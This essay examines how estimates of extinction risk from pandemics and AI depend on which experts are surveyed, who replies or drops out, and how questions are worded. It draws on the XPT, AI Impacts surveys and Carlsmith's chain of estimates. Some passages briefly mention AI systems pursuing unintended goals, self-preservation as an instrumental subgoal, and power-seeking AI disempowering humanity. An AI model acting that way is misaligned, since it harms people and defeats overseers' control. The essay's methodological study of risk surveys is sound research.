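Without a track record to consult, a researcher might choose the people whom other experts respect. Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011), in *Expert Status and Performance*, tested whether respected experts are more accurate. They held six workshops in Australia and New Zealand with 123 participants from fields such as medicine, epidemiology, veterinary science and ecology. Some were relative novices, and others had decades of experience.

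The participants briefly described their training and work to one another. Each then privately scored everyone in the room, including themselves, from 0 to 10 on how well they expected that person to do in a test. A person's status was measured as the average score their colleagues gave them. The test had five to ten factual questions from the group's field, with answers from sources such as unpublished experiments and regulatory databases. People answered alone, discussed the results as a group and then privately answered again.

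Workshop participants agreed closely about who the experts were. The correlation between people's own scores and the scores their colleagues gave them was 0.85 across all the workshops. The correlation was high even in workshops where most people were strangers and had introduced themselves for only about a minute. People with more years of experience also tended to get higher scores.

Status was a poor guide to accuracy. Across the workshops, the correlation between the two ranged from −0.22 to 0.39 before discussion and from −0.12 to 0.47 after it, and none was statistically significant. A positive correlation means that higher-status people did better. Burgman and colleagues say that each group had at least one person who was consistently fairly accurate, but that the only way to find that person was to test everyone.

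That doesn't prove that status is useless. No workshop had more than 25 participants, so a moderate correlation could easily fall short of statistical significance, and after discussion the higher-status people did at least slightly better in five of the six. The average correlation across the six, weighted by group size, was about 0.18, which would mean that status accounted for roughly 3% of the variation in accuracy. The study also compared professionals only with each other, so it can't show that a member of the public would have done as well.

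*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* reports similar results for 76 participants, most of whom had previously given expert advice on the Great Barrier Reef. Performance did not clearly differ by age, title, employer or how people had been recruited, which for 18 of them was through recommendations from other participants. However, those who had published at least one paper or technical report seemed better calibrated than those who had published nothing.

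In both studies the researchers knew the answers, so they could check whether reputation was misleading. Nobody can make that check for extinction, so peer nomination, in which known experts name other experts, becomes circular. A researcher who wants nominations must first decide whom to ask. If she starts with AI safety researchers, they will probably name people whose work they know and respect, and those people will name others like themselves. If she starts with economists, she may end up with a completely different panel whose members are just as confident in one another's expertise.

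Peer judgement works better when colleagues can see results. Kahneman and Klein say peer judgement is the most common way of identifying experts in Klein's research tradition. Their example is firefighters who say a fire would not have spread so far under a different captain. Those firefighters have watched both captains at work. Someone who nominates an expert on extinction has seen papers, talks and arguments, but has never seen an estimate turn out to be right.

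Goldman suggests escaping the circle by starting with a few people who have proved themselves through their record. A novice can then reasonably trust those they train or recommend. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, likewise expect experts to show superior performance that can be repeated. But nobody has a record of that kind on the probability of extinction, so a novice has no proven expert to start from.

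Some undeserved reputations may correct themselves. Van de Rijt, in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, reanalysed experiments in which people could see that an inferior option was popular, and found that the better options gained ground in every one. He argues that mismatches between popularity and quality usually correct themselves. This presumably happens because people can partly judge quality for themselves. Colleagues can likewise spot a bad argument about extinction, so reputations for good reasoning might correct themselves in the same way, but reputations for accurate estimates would not, because colleagues can't check how accurate the estimates are.

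### Dividing a catastrophe into fields

An engineered pandemic that causes human extinction would need several things to happen. Someone would have to be able to make a sufficiently dangerous pathogen ($C$) and then release it, deliberately or by accident ($R$). Public health measures would have to fail across the world ($F$), and isolated groups would have to die as well or be unable to recover ($N$). The probability of extinction by this route is

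$$P(C) \times P(R \mid C) \times P(F \mid C, R) \times P(N \mid C, R, F).$$

Virologists know most about the first factor. They can say how existing viruses behave and how hard they are to change, but they have less experience with organisms that don't exist yet. The second factor depends largely on intent. People who study terrorism and state weapons programmes know about past attempts at mass killing, but there have been few such attempts, and Shanteau lists intelligence analysts among the professions that perform poorly.

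Epidemiologists and public health officials have fought real outbreaks and seen which measures worked, but none has faced a pathogen designed to kill everybody. Whether isolated survivors could sustain a population is a question for anthropologists, demographers and population biologists. They may know how many people live with little outside contact and how small a group can be and still survive, but their work doesn't require them to know much virology.

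A virologist who estimates the probability of extinction is therefore an expert on one factor and at best a well-read amateur on the other three, and the same is true of each of the other specialists.

An analyst could ask each specialist for one factor and multiply the answers. Rae and Alexander say that splitting up a problem like this lets outsiders follow how the analyst reached the total, and that errors in the parts may cancel out. But they call the evidence mixed, because the analyst may divide the problem wrongly and the experts may misunderstand which part they are being asked about. Errors in the same direction also multiply. If all four specialists give figures three times too high, the result is 81 times too high.

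The factors are hard to separate. People who wanted to kill everyone would presumably plan for isolated communities, so the demographer's answer depends on who released the pathogen and why. Someone has to understand all four fields well enough to ask each specialist the right question. No profession trains people to do that for extinction, and none gets feedback on it.

With AI, people disagree even about which fields should count as expertise. Machine-learning researchers know how current systems work and have some idea of what the next ones will do. Safety researchers have thought most about how a system could pursue goals its developers didn't intend. Economists and political scientists know more about how quickly companies adopt a technology and whether governments manage to restrain it. Forecasters may know little about any of this, but they have practice assigning probabilities to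 uncertain events.

Carlsmith's chain of estimates draws on nearly all of these fields, but he estimated every step himself. Karger and colleagues, writing before the XPT, left open how a tournament should combine generalists and specialists because nobody knew who would do best. They thought the most useful participants were more likely to be people who keep adjusting their beliefs about the near future than to be visionaries.

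### Is partial expertise better than none?

A virologist knows something about pandemics, but researchers disagree about how much such knowledge improves estimates. Mizrahi argues in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* that experts' judgements under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than those of novices, and that experts have much the same biases. Burgman and colleagues say that experts generally estimate facts in their own field better than laypeople do. Rae and Alexander describe a test in which insurance underwriters judged some mortality risks only slightly better than laypeople, although the questions closely matched their daily work.

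Knowing more can even do harm. Yates, McDaniel and Brown investigated earlier findings that novices forecast share prices better than people who knew more. Rae and Alexander report that when experts go beyond their data, they tend to give narrower ranges than laypeople without being more accurate. The narrower range may lead a listener to trust the expert's figure more than the layperson's without good reason.

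Partial expertise is most useful when experts answer only the part of the question that their field covers, and when the field understands that part well. Their estimate then sets an upper limit on the probability of the whole catastrophe, because a product of probabilities can't be larger than its smallest factor. For example, astronomers put the probability of a large asteroid impact very low. Extinction from such an impact can't be more likely than the impact itself, even though astronomers don't know whether people would survive the aftermath.

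This only works for low figures. If virologists were certain that someone could make a sufficiently dangerous pathogen, the total could still be anything from zero to one, depending on the other three factors. To limit the estimated risk from pandemics or AI as astronomers have done for asteroids, some field would need an equally well-founded low figure for a step that every route to extinction must include. The best candidate may be the last step, killing the people in remote places, which the XPT's sceptics thought extremely hard. They may be right, but it is also the step nobody has any experience with.

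## How much depends on which experts are asked?

Before the space shuttle Challenger broke up in January 1986, people at NASA disagreed about how likely such an accident was. The physicist Richard Feynman reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, his appendix to the official report on the disaster, that their estimates ranged from roughly 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher figures and managers the very low ones. Feynman calculated that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

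NASA flew the shuttles 135 times before retiring them in 2011 and lost two, Challenger and Columbia, or about one flight in 68. If the risk had been 1 in 100 on every flight, the chance of losing at least two would have been about 39%. At the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000, it would have been less than one in a million. The real risk must have changed as NASA altered the design, but hardly by enough to make the managers' figure plausible.

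The engineers and the managers both knew the shuttle well, and an outsider could reasonably have called either group experts. If she had polled four engineers and three managers, her median estimate would have been about 1 in 100. With three engineers and four managers, it would have been about 1 in 100,000.

The more worried group was closer to the truth, but that is poor evidence that worried experts are usually right. People remember this disagreement because of the accident, and similar worries about a machine that then works for decades don't lead to a presidential commission. The case is still good evidence that a median can depend heavily on who is on the panel.

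Estimates of the chance of extinction can't be checked against a record of past outcomes, so a reader has to look at how people came to take part in the survey. A selection effect is a difference between the people who answered and the people the survey was meant to hear from. It can arise at four points: some people never enter the field, the organiser may not list some who do, some of those listed don't reply, and some who reply drop out before the end.

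### Who enters the field

Suppose that 1,000 people might take up the study of some risk. A hundred of them think its probability is 20%, and the other 900 think it is 0.1%. The median is 0.1% and the mean is 2.1%. Now suppose the worried are ten times as likely to make a career of it, so that 50 of the hundred enter the field and only 45 of the 900. The field now has 95 members, and 50 of them say 20%. Its median is 20%, and its mean is

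$$\frac{50 \times 20\% + 45 \times 0.1\%}{95} \approx 10.6\%.$$

The median has risen two hundredfold and the mean fivefold, although nobody has changed their mind.

The median is very sensitive here because the example has only two opinions. If worried experts were eight times as likely to enter, 40 of them would face 45 of the others, and the median would fall back to 0.1%, while the mean would still be 9.5%. Real opinions are more spread out, so a real median would move more gradually.

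A tenfold bias can build up over several stages. If worried people are 1.8 times as likely as others to enter the field, and the same ratio applies to getting onto the list, replying and staying to the end, they are more than ten times as likely to be in the final sample.

Nobody knows the real ratio for any existential risk. Probably few people devote their careers to a danger they consider negligible, but for AI there may also be selection in the other direction. Someone who expects advanced AI to kill everyone might refuse to help build it, which would leave the optimists in machine-learning research. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) mentions this as a possible reason why AI researchers' estimates are too low.

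### Whom the organiser lists

The XPT's organisers recruited experts by contacting university departments, research labs and groups working on existential risk, and by advertising on blogs and Twitter. Hundreds of people expressed interest. Two analysts independently sorted the applicants by their publications and work history, and a third settled any disagreements after a group discussion. The organisers chose 80 people: 32 specialists in AI, 15 in long-run risks generally, 12 in biological risks, 12 in nuclear weapons and 9 in climate.

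The panel's mix of specialists affects any median for the experts as a whole. AI specialists made up 40% of the panel and climate specialists 11%. If those shares had been reversed, the experts' estimate of total extinction risk might have been quite different, even if no individual's answer had changed.

One of the advertisements, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good, and many give existential risk a high priority. The organisers wanted people who had studied the subject "formally or informally" and could spare at least three hours a week for 12 to 16 weeks. They offered between $2,000 and $10,000, depending on engagement and accuracy. They also appealed to readers' wish to have an impact, quoting the philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of the movement, who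 called taking part "a very high-impact activity". A biologist who puts the chance of extinction at one in a million would probably not have been reading that forum, and the appeal would have meant less to her if she had.

About 42% of the experts later reported having attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. This difference could explain some of the gap between the two groups' forecasts. Half the experts put extinction by 2100 at 6% or more, and even if every meetup attendee was in that half, about one in seven of the other experts was too. But in that extreme case, most of the other experts would have given less than 6%, possibly far less. Separate medians for attendees and non-attendees would show how close the truth is to that extreme.

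There is also some evidence that the experts were not just repeating the movement's views. A reader commenting under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement noticed that the experts' median for extinction from nuclear war, 0.55%, is more than five times Ord's figure for existential catastrophe from the same cause. Ord is another of the movement's founders, and his figure should if anything be higher, because existential catastrophe includes more outcomes than extinction.

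AI Impacts recruits survey respondents from lists of published authors rather than through personal networks. When it expanded from two publication venues to six in 2023, Grace and colleagues checked whether this had changed the results, and respondents from the original two seemed to hold very similar opinions to the full sample. But all six venues publish AI research, so the check can't show how economists or people who study how governments regulate technology would have answered.

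### Who replies

The 2023 survey went to 18,459 working email addresses, and 15% of the recipients answered. Suppose that 45% of those who answered put the risk from AI at 10% or more, which is within the range of results for the different question wordings. The share among everyone contacted could then be anywhere from about 7%, if all those who did not answer would have given less than 10%, to 92%, if they would all have given 10% or more. Neither extreme is plausible, but the range can be narrowed only by making assumptions about the 85% who did not answer.

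Grace and colleagues had some grounds for such assumptions. They described the topic vaguely, as the future of AI progress, so that recipients' opinions would not affect whether they replied. They also paid $50 for a survey that took about 16 minutes, after a trial in which offering money substantially raised the response rate. The money presumably appealed to recipients whether or not they were worried about AI. But the emails linked to the earlier surveys, which had been in the news, so some recipients could have guessed what the survey would ask.

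Grace and colleagues also looked up public information on 369 people who had replied and 589 who had not. Researchers in industry were 61% as likely to respond as the average recipient; the figure was 66% for women and 69% for people with at least 1,000 citations. The low response from industry probably made little difference, because the median estimate of extinction or severe disempowerment was 5% in both industry and academia. People in Asia were also somewhat less likely to reply, and respondents who had taken their first degree there gave a median of 10%, so a fuller response from Asia might have raised the overall figure slightly. The public information does not show whether non-responders thought differently about AI risk, which matters most.

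To see how large that difference would have to be, suppose that only 30% of the researchers on the list would have given a probability of 10% or more. To make up 45% of the replies, they would have needed a response rate of 22.5%, compared with about 12% for the others. That gap is large for a vague, paid invitation, but not absurd. Only about a tenth of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of machines smarter than people, so committed worriers did not dominate the sample.

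Changes in who replies can also distort comparisons between years. AI Impacts got replies from about 10% of the addresses it wrote to in 2024, compared with 14% in 2023, counting dead addresses in both years. Part of the median's rise from 5% to 10% could therefore come from a change in who replied. Economists have the same problem with panels of inflation forecasters, whose average forecast can move when members leave and people with different views replace them.

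### Who stays

By the end of the XPT, 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. A reader who cited these figures when commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement thought they reflected who had chosen to join. A four-month tournament is a familiar way for a superforecaster to spend time but an odd choice for a working scientist, and the reader suspected that the scientists who joined were unusually open to unconventional ideas, including arguments that humanity may soon die out. This is plausible but untested. He suggested checking it by giving all the participants a personality test.

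A median can be badly distorted when experts drop out of a panel. If 35 of 80 experts say 10% and 45 say 1%, the median is 1%. If 11 of the first group and 30 of the second then leave, the panel has lost 51% of its members and the median rises to 10%.

The XPT, though, usually kept the forecasts of people who dropped out. About 17 of the 89 superforecasters left, yet the results for extinction from AI include 88 superforecasters, so nearly all of those who left had answered first. The dropouts may have affected the arguments more than the medians. About 39 experts and 72 superforecasters remained to debate, and the finding that neither group persuaded the other applies mainly to them.

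The reasons participants gave for staying or leaving had no obvious connection to how worried they were about existential catastrophe. One stayed because he had promised to, thought the world needed more forecasting and wanted the money. Another spent about 90 minutes on a single question about pandemics and gradually lost his motivation. If most of the experts who left did so for reasons like that, half of the experts could have left without biasing the results.

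### Are people worried because they know more?

Suppose instead that the 95 people in the worked example had entered the field at random, all believing that the risk was 0.1%, and that years of study had then convinced 50 of them that it was 20%. A survey would produce the same median of 20% and the same mean of 10.6%, but the figures would reflect what people learned from studying the subject, and a newcomer would have reason to take them seriously.

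In other fields, specialists often worry more than outsiders because they know more. Lung specialists worry more about smoking than most people do, and nobody dismisses their warnings by saying that people who fear lung disease become lung specialists. If worry alone disqualified experts, no field's experts could warn of a danger. Someone who was worried before entering a field may also have been persuaded by a good argument, in which case the field has selected people who noticed the evidence early. The 900 people whose median estimate was 0.1% may have thought little about the question, so their median is not obviously the right standard of comparison.

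Some survey results fit this explanation. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, researchers who had thought a lot about the question gave a median of 9%, while those who had thought little about it gave 5%. But Grace and colleagues concede that people who think a lot about the dangers may do so because they were already concerned.

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field (2025) examined what AI experts know about the arguments for worrying by asking 111 of them how well they knew various technical terms and whether they agreed with statements about AI risk. One term was instrumental convergence, the prediction that advanced AI systems with quite different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as self-preservation. Of those surveyed, 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. Those who knew it better were less likely to agree that people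 generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI. Similarly, only 15% of those familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than people) thought we could always just turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

Field suggests that much scepticism about AI risk may come from not knowing the literature. His data are also consistent with worried people being more likely to read it. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the "overstated" view was only 0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers.

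The sample makes even that correlation hard to interpret. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading machine-learning conference, and about 10% replied. Most of the safety researchers came from a fellowship in Cambridge that he had attended and that funded the survey. The group was very small, since all nine average scores he reports for it are consistent with seven respondents. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average agreement that people overstate the risks was 1.57, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. Safety researchers would also be expected to know the terms of their own field, so these few people could have produced a good part of the correlation even if familiarity made no difference among everyone else.

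Kestin and Soares provide an extreme case of self-selection. In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics teacher, then questioned him and raised counterarguments. About 180 people attended, and 89 filled in a questionnaire both before and after. Before the event, their median estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment from AI was in the 40–60% band, compared with 5% among AI researchers in 2023.

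The wording accounts for some of that difference, because the Harvard audience had to assume that companies would develop AI largely unimpeded. A better comparison comes from a statement that was also used in other polls, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Before the talk, 93% of the audience agreed with it, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll and only about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. Opinion may have shifted by 2026, but much of the gap is probably due to who was attracted by a provocative book title.

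The audience members who had read most about AI risk did not arrive with higher estimates than the rest. But such an audience can't fairly test whether studying the subject makes people worried, because people who knew little about it and weren't worried had hardly any reason to come.

After the event, the median rose to the 60–80% band. Of the 15 people who had known only a little beforehand, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered theirs, and none raised them. Learning about a subject can therefore change people's estimates quickly, but these newcomers had learned largely from one of the best-known advocates of one side. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that the newcomers may also have felt some pressure to agree with him.

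### How to tell the explanations apart

The most direct test would be to record people's views before they enter a field. A researcher could ask a thousand new doctoral students in computer science about AI risk, then ask them again five years later. If selection explains the gap, those who went into safety research would have been more worried from the start, and their estimates would have changed no more than their classmates'. If study explains it, their estimates would have been similar to their classmates' at first and diverged later.

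The XPT's organisers collected similar data on a small scale by asking applicants about their views on existential risk in a required form. Comparing the answers of those who were accepted with those of the other applicants would show whether screening had favoured people who were more worried, but it would not cover people who never applied.

The remedy for non-response is to ask fewer people and work harder to get an answer from each. The rewards in the 2023 AI Impacts survey could have cost up to about $139,000. For $120,000, a researcher could offer $500 each to 300 people picked at random and pay for 240 replies if 80% accepted. If 45% of those who replied put the risk at 10% or more, the share among all 300 would have to be between 36% and 56%, compared with 7% to 92% at a 15% response rate. The smaller sample would have a sampling error of about six percentage points either way. Since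 the names would still come from a list of AI researchers, the survey would not explain why people become AI researchers.

An organiser could test how studying the arguments about AI affects people's estimates by paying outsiders to study them. The reader with the theory about openness suggested recruiting academics and doctoral students who work on unrelated subjects. A randomly chosen half could spend a hundred hours on the arguments, and the other half could spend the same time on another subject, such as earthquakes. If the first group ended up with much higher estimates, personality and prior worry could not explain the difference.

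The tournament's superforecasters were mostly outsiders to the subject. Only 11% of them had spent more than 200 hours on existential risk in the year before the tournament, compared with 44% of the experts. They then spent months reading and debating the experts' arguments and remained far less worried, which is evidence against the idea that anyone who studies the matter will come to share the experts' estimates. But three hours a week for 16 weeks is only 48 hours, much less than a career. Superforecasters, like the experts, are also a selected group. They are chosen for their accuracy on short-range questions, where predicting little change is often right.

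Field's survey also included a small randomised experiment in which some participants read a short passage about the dangers of AI and others read a news article that didn't mention extinction. The choice of reading had no clear effect on their opinions, but five minutes of reading is unlikely to change a researcher's view of their own field. The results of a longer study would depend heavily on who chose the reading. Outsiders who spent a hundred hours with Soares's book and its admirers might well become more worried, and a different reading list might make them less worried.

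None of these studies would show whether the people who changed their minds had become more accurate. The closest evidence comes from questions that have since resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the XPT's experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate on 38 of these questions.

### What an organiser should disclose

Survey organisers should start by explaining how they found the experts. Kruger, Saletta and colleagues (2024) did this for an expert survey published in a journal on misinformation. They report that they invited 304 people, found through mailing lists, professional networks and authorship of relevant publications, and relied on reputation and referrals. Readers can then see the risk that the invitees already knew and agreed with one another.

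The organiser should also publish the invitation, the payment, and how many people were invited, replied, answered each question and finished. For a tournament, publishing the first forecasts of people who left alongside those of people who stayed would show whether the two groups differed. Affiliations are most useful when the results are broken down by affiliation. Separate medians for people who had and hadn't attended meetups would show whether their forecasts differed, which the 42% figure alone does not.

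It would also be useful to state how strong a selection effect would have to be to change the main result. Many readers will think it possible that worried experts were twice as likely to reply as others, but if changing the result would take a fiftyfold difference, most will stop being concerned about selection.

The XPT's organisers warned in an appendix that they could not claim that those who signed up represented the experts in each field. A reader who quoted this warning expected most people to forget it when drawing conclusions from the results. People would be less likely to forget it if it appeared in the same sentence as the 6%.

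## How much depends on how the question is put?

The same people can give very different estimates when the question changes. The clearest demonstration is a public survey that the XPT's organisers ran for comparison with the tournament. They recruited 912 college graduates through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and asked for the probability of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage. The median answer was 5%, compared with 1% for the superforecasters and 6% for the experts. For extinction caused by AI, the survey median was 2%.

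Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that these answers first made him wonder whether the organisers had learned anything by asking experts. The organisers then gave the same group a different form, which listed ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from a lightning strike in their lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Respondents then filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance" of extinction. This time the median was 1 in 15 million. For extinction caused by AI it was 1 in 30 million, which people sometimes misquote as the chance of extinction from any cause.

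The estimate of total extinction risk fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million, a factor of 750,000. The XPT's experts and superforecasters, who argued for months, differed on the same question by a factor of six.

### The format or the examples?

The organisers changed both the number format and the information on the form, so the experiment can't show how much of the fall came from the odds format and how much from the examples. They also asked people a second time, which may have suggested that their first answers were too high. A group that answered the percentage question twice would have shown whether asking again had an effect.

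The answer format alone could affect the estimates. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) reports that people generally perceive a risk of "5%" as smaller than one of "1 in 20". Someone with only a vague sense that extinction is unlikely might therefore give a higher probability when answering in percentages. Very small probabilities are also awkward to write as percentages. Anyone who wanted to answer 1 in 15 million on the first form had to type something like 0.0000067%.

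A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement thought the effect would persist with hardly any examples, because people mostly see odds in lotteries and percentages in elections. Another reader expected the examples to matter more and proposed a test with two groups. One group would see the coin, the lightning and the president as percentages (50%, 0.0003% and 0.00001%). The other would answer in odds but see only less extreme examples, such as 1 in 6 for a die roll and 1 in 100 for dying in a car accident. If only the first group gave tiny estimates, the examples would be the cause.

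The organisers' follow-up gives some support to that view. When they removed the least likely events from the list, several people gave the lowest number that remained. Karger thinks these people may be badly calibrated, or may just mean that the risk is very low. If they only meant "very low", the median of 1 in 15 million partly reflects the organisers' decision to mention the president, and a list that went down to 1 in 10 billion might have produced a lower median.

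Examples can also improve an estimate. Karger asked his interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, to estimate the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed less than one in a million. After he told her the figure for lightning, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000. The true figure is about 1 in 50,000. The example raised her estimate, so examples don't always make risks seem smaller. But this was one guess about a cause of death with good records, and Karger does not yet know whether examples help on average.

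The ratio of the median for AI to the median for all causes barely changed between the two forms. It was two-fifths in percentages and half in odds. Two pairs of medians are weak evidence, but they fit the idea that people have some sense of how dangers compare but very little sense of how large any of them is.

### Would experts change their answers too?

A member of the institute's staff, commenting on the announcement in a personal capacity, thought the format probably affected the tournament's participants less than the public, because most experts had already thought through their views and superforecasters are more fluent with probabilities.

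The reader who had raised the problem agreed, but objected that this doesn't show how much smaller the effect would be. Suppose odds and examples would have lowered the superforecasters' estimates a thousandfold and the experts' ten-thousandfold, both far smaller drops than the public's. The superforecasters' median for extinction would still fall from 1% to 1 in 100,000, and the experts' from 6% to about 1 in 170,000, making the experts the less worried group.

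Knowing about probability does not fully protect people from misjudging it either. In an experiment published in 1948, people behaved as if low probabilities were higher than they were, and professors of mathematics, statistics and psychology showed the same pattern as students. Giving experts and superforecasters both forms of the question would test this directly. The institute had not done so when Karger spoke to Rodriguez in September 2024, although he said it might.

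The tournament may also have influenced its participants by showing them other people's estimates. Its background material on AI risk listed seven earlier ones: 5%, 1 in 10, 5%, 5%, "0 to 10%", 0.05% and 5%. People tend to stay close to a number they have just seen, an effect called anchoring, and one reader wondered whether it was a coincidence that the experts' median was close to 5%. One participant, who put the risk at 22%, suspected that others had taken Ord's and Carlsmith's estimates as the most pessimistic respectable position and had not wanted to go higher.

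The forecasts don't settle whether the list anchored the forecasters. The AI experts' first, private answers gave a median of 6% for extinction from AI by 2100, which looks like anchoring on 5%, but their final median was 3%. The superforecasters had the same material but started at 0.5% and finished at 0.38%, so the list can't have influenced everyone equally. The experts may have been more susceptible to it, or many of them may have known these figures for years and been anchored by them before the study.

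A forecaster can also reasonably learn something from an earlier estimate, especially if she has no view of her own, but it would be a mistake to treat four figures of 5% as four independent findings. The organisers could have measured the effect of seeing earlier estimates by hiding the list from some participants and showing others a list with most of the figures at 0.05%.

### Naming the danger

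AI Impacts asked three versions of the question in 2023. The median answer was 10% for the version about human inability to control advanced AI, and 5% for the general version about AI advances. The narrower question probably got higher estimates because it describes how the disaster would happen. Psychologists have found that people often give an event a higher probability when they are told a way it could happen, because that makes it easier to imagine. Respondents to the general question have to think of the ways themselves, and they may not think of many.

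Changing the wording moved at most about one researcher in ten to an answer of 10% or more, so the doubling was a smaller change than it sounds.

Limiting the general question to the next hundred years made no difference to the median. Perhaps researchers think that nearly all the danger falls within a century. Or they may have been reporting a general impression of how dangerous AI is, without giving much thought to the date.

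None of these versions tested the answer format, since respondents always wrote in their own number. Kestin and Soares adapted the general question for their Harvard audience and had respondents choose from ranges instead. They list this among the reasons their results are hard to compare with those of AI Impacts.

### What people mean by 1%

*How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) reports that most people are more comfortable describing a probability in words than in numbers. It proposes questioning experts in plain language, with each question set next to a vertical scale marked with both numbers and phrases. In one example, the expert judges how far a tumour has spread, given its shape and length. The method's designers ran four studies to develop the phrases and place them on the scale.

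People who answer a survey about extinction usually have to do this translation themselves. Karger gives the example of a *New York Times* journalist who asked Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, for the probability that AI would cause human extinction. In Karger's paraphrase, Khan said she had to be an optimist, and when the journalist asked whether that meant zero, she said no, maybe 15%. She seems to have meant "not very likely", but 15% is close to Ord's one in six, which made headlines because it was so high.

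Sometimes the survey designer decides which words go with which probabilities. *Public Opinion about Existential Risk* describes a 2015 study by Randle and Eckersley in which the lowest available answer was 1 in 100, labelled "No chance, almost no chance". A respondent who believed the risk was one in a million had to choose an answer ten thousand times too high. The label for 2 in 10 was "Slight possibility", so Ord's estimate would have ranked below a slight possibility.

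Letting people type in their own number avoids this problem, but many still think in whole percentages. For them, 1% is the smallest answer above zero, so it can mean anything from about 1 in 100 to a bare possibility. An answer of 0% can mean either that the person thinks extinction is impossible or that they rounded a tiny probability down.

The public's answers on nuclear war seem to be rounded in this way. In the XPT's percentage survey, the median chance of extinction from nuclear war was 1% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If the risk were 1% for the eight years from 2022 to 2030 and continued at the same rate, it would reach about 3.5% by 2050 and 9% by 2100. People probably used "1%" to mean "small" both times, though they might have believed that nearly all the danger before 2050 lay in the first eight years.

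In *How important is the end of humanity?* (Coleman and Caviola, 2023), the median American also gave human extinction a 5% chance this century. Yet respondents thought preventing extinction should be society's highest priority only if the chance reached around 30%. They may have believed that other problems should come before a 1-in-20 chance that everyone dies. Or they may have written 5% to mean that extinction was a remote possibility, in which case ranking it below more immediate problems would be unsurprising.

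### Breaking the question into parts

One way to avoid picking a round number for the whole catastrophe is to estimate its parts. Carlsmith's first four steps multiplied to about 14%. He then gave 40% to the power-seeking going so far that AI systems permanently disempowered nearly all of humanity, and 95% to this being an existential catastrophe. The whole chain is

$$0.65 \times 0.80 \times 0.40 \times 0.65 \times 0.40 \times 0.95 \approx 0.05.$$

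Multiplying is correct if every step has to happen and each probability assumes that the earlier steps already have. The second condition is hard to meet. At the fifth step, Carlsmith had to imagine a world in which people had built and deployed strategic AI systems, failed to make them safe, and suffered more than a trillion dollars of damage. A disaster that seems far-fetched today might look quite likely in that world. Someone who doesn't fully imagine it will estimate too low a probability, and if they do so at several steps, the errors multiply.

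People may also give answers nearer the middle of the scale when a step is hard to think about. One XPT participant suspected that this biased chains like Carlsmith's towards answers of around 5%, and recalled that perhaps an eighth of his group had borrowed the model and filled in their own numbers. His suspicion is plausible, because Carlsmith's product is the same as if he had answered 61% at every step. A person who always answers 61% will get 23% from a chain of three steps, 5% from six and 0.7% from ten. Whoever draws up the chain chooses the number of steps, and can usually tell the same story in three or in ten.

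Whoever writes the chain also chooses whether it ends in disaster or survival. Suppose someone lists six things that must all go right for humanity to survive advanced AI, such as developers noticing the danger in time and governments restraining reckless developers. If a respondent gives each a 61% chance, the chance of survival is 5% and the chance of disaster is 95%. Neither a list of obstacles to disaster nor a list of requirements for survival is absurd, since both exist, but it would be strange for a respondent's view to depend on which list they were sent.

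Listing separate routes to disaster raises the total in a similar way. If there are $n$ independent routes and each has probability $p$, the chance that at least one of them leads to disaster is

$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

A respondent who writes 1% for anything she considers very unlikely will give 1% if asked about extinction as a whole. If the survey instead lists ten routes to extinction and she writes 1% beside each, her answers combine to 9.6%, and with twenty routes they combine to 18%. The figure rises because the survey lists more routes, even though she is no more worried.

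Either method can still correct an estimate, because a list of routes may remind people of a danger they had overlooked, and a chain of steps may remind them of an obstacle. Carlsmith's chain covers only one kind of AI disaster, and only until 2070, so his estimate for all AI catastrophes should have been higher than 5%. An organiser can check for inconsistent answers by asking for the total both directly and in parts, then showing respondents where the two conflict. For example, someone who gives 1% to extinction from all biological causes and 0.8% to extinction from natural pandemics has implied that four-fifths of the biological risk is natural, and may want to change one of the answers.

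### Getting the same answer twice

An estimate is reliable if the same person gives the same answer when asked again, and valid if it tracks the actual risk. Someone who writes 5% for every danger, whatever she learns about it, gives perfectly reliable estimates, but they are no use for telling a large risk from a small one.

Reliability is much easier to measure. Zhu, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, gave 1,147 people a series of surveys about uncertain quantities. Some questions asked for the probability that a quantity would fall in a given range. Others gave a probability and asked for the matching value, such as the one the quantity had a 25% chance of exceeding. Participants answered some of the questions twice, with the formats reversed the second time. A survey organiser could use the second format for extinction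 by asking for the year by which its chance reaches 1%. Respondents would no longer have to come up with a tiny probability, but they would still need some idea of what a 1% chance is.

The XPT's participants were fairly reliable in this sense, since most of them barely changed their estimates in four months. That could be because they had thought carefully, or because they remembered what they had written and had defended it in front of their team. Carlsmith, by contrast, said about a year after publishing his 5% estimate that it had risen to more than 10%. Such a change makes an estimate less reliable, but could also make it more valid if he had learned something in the meantime.

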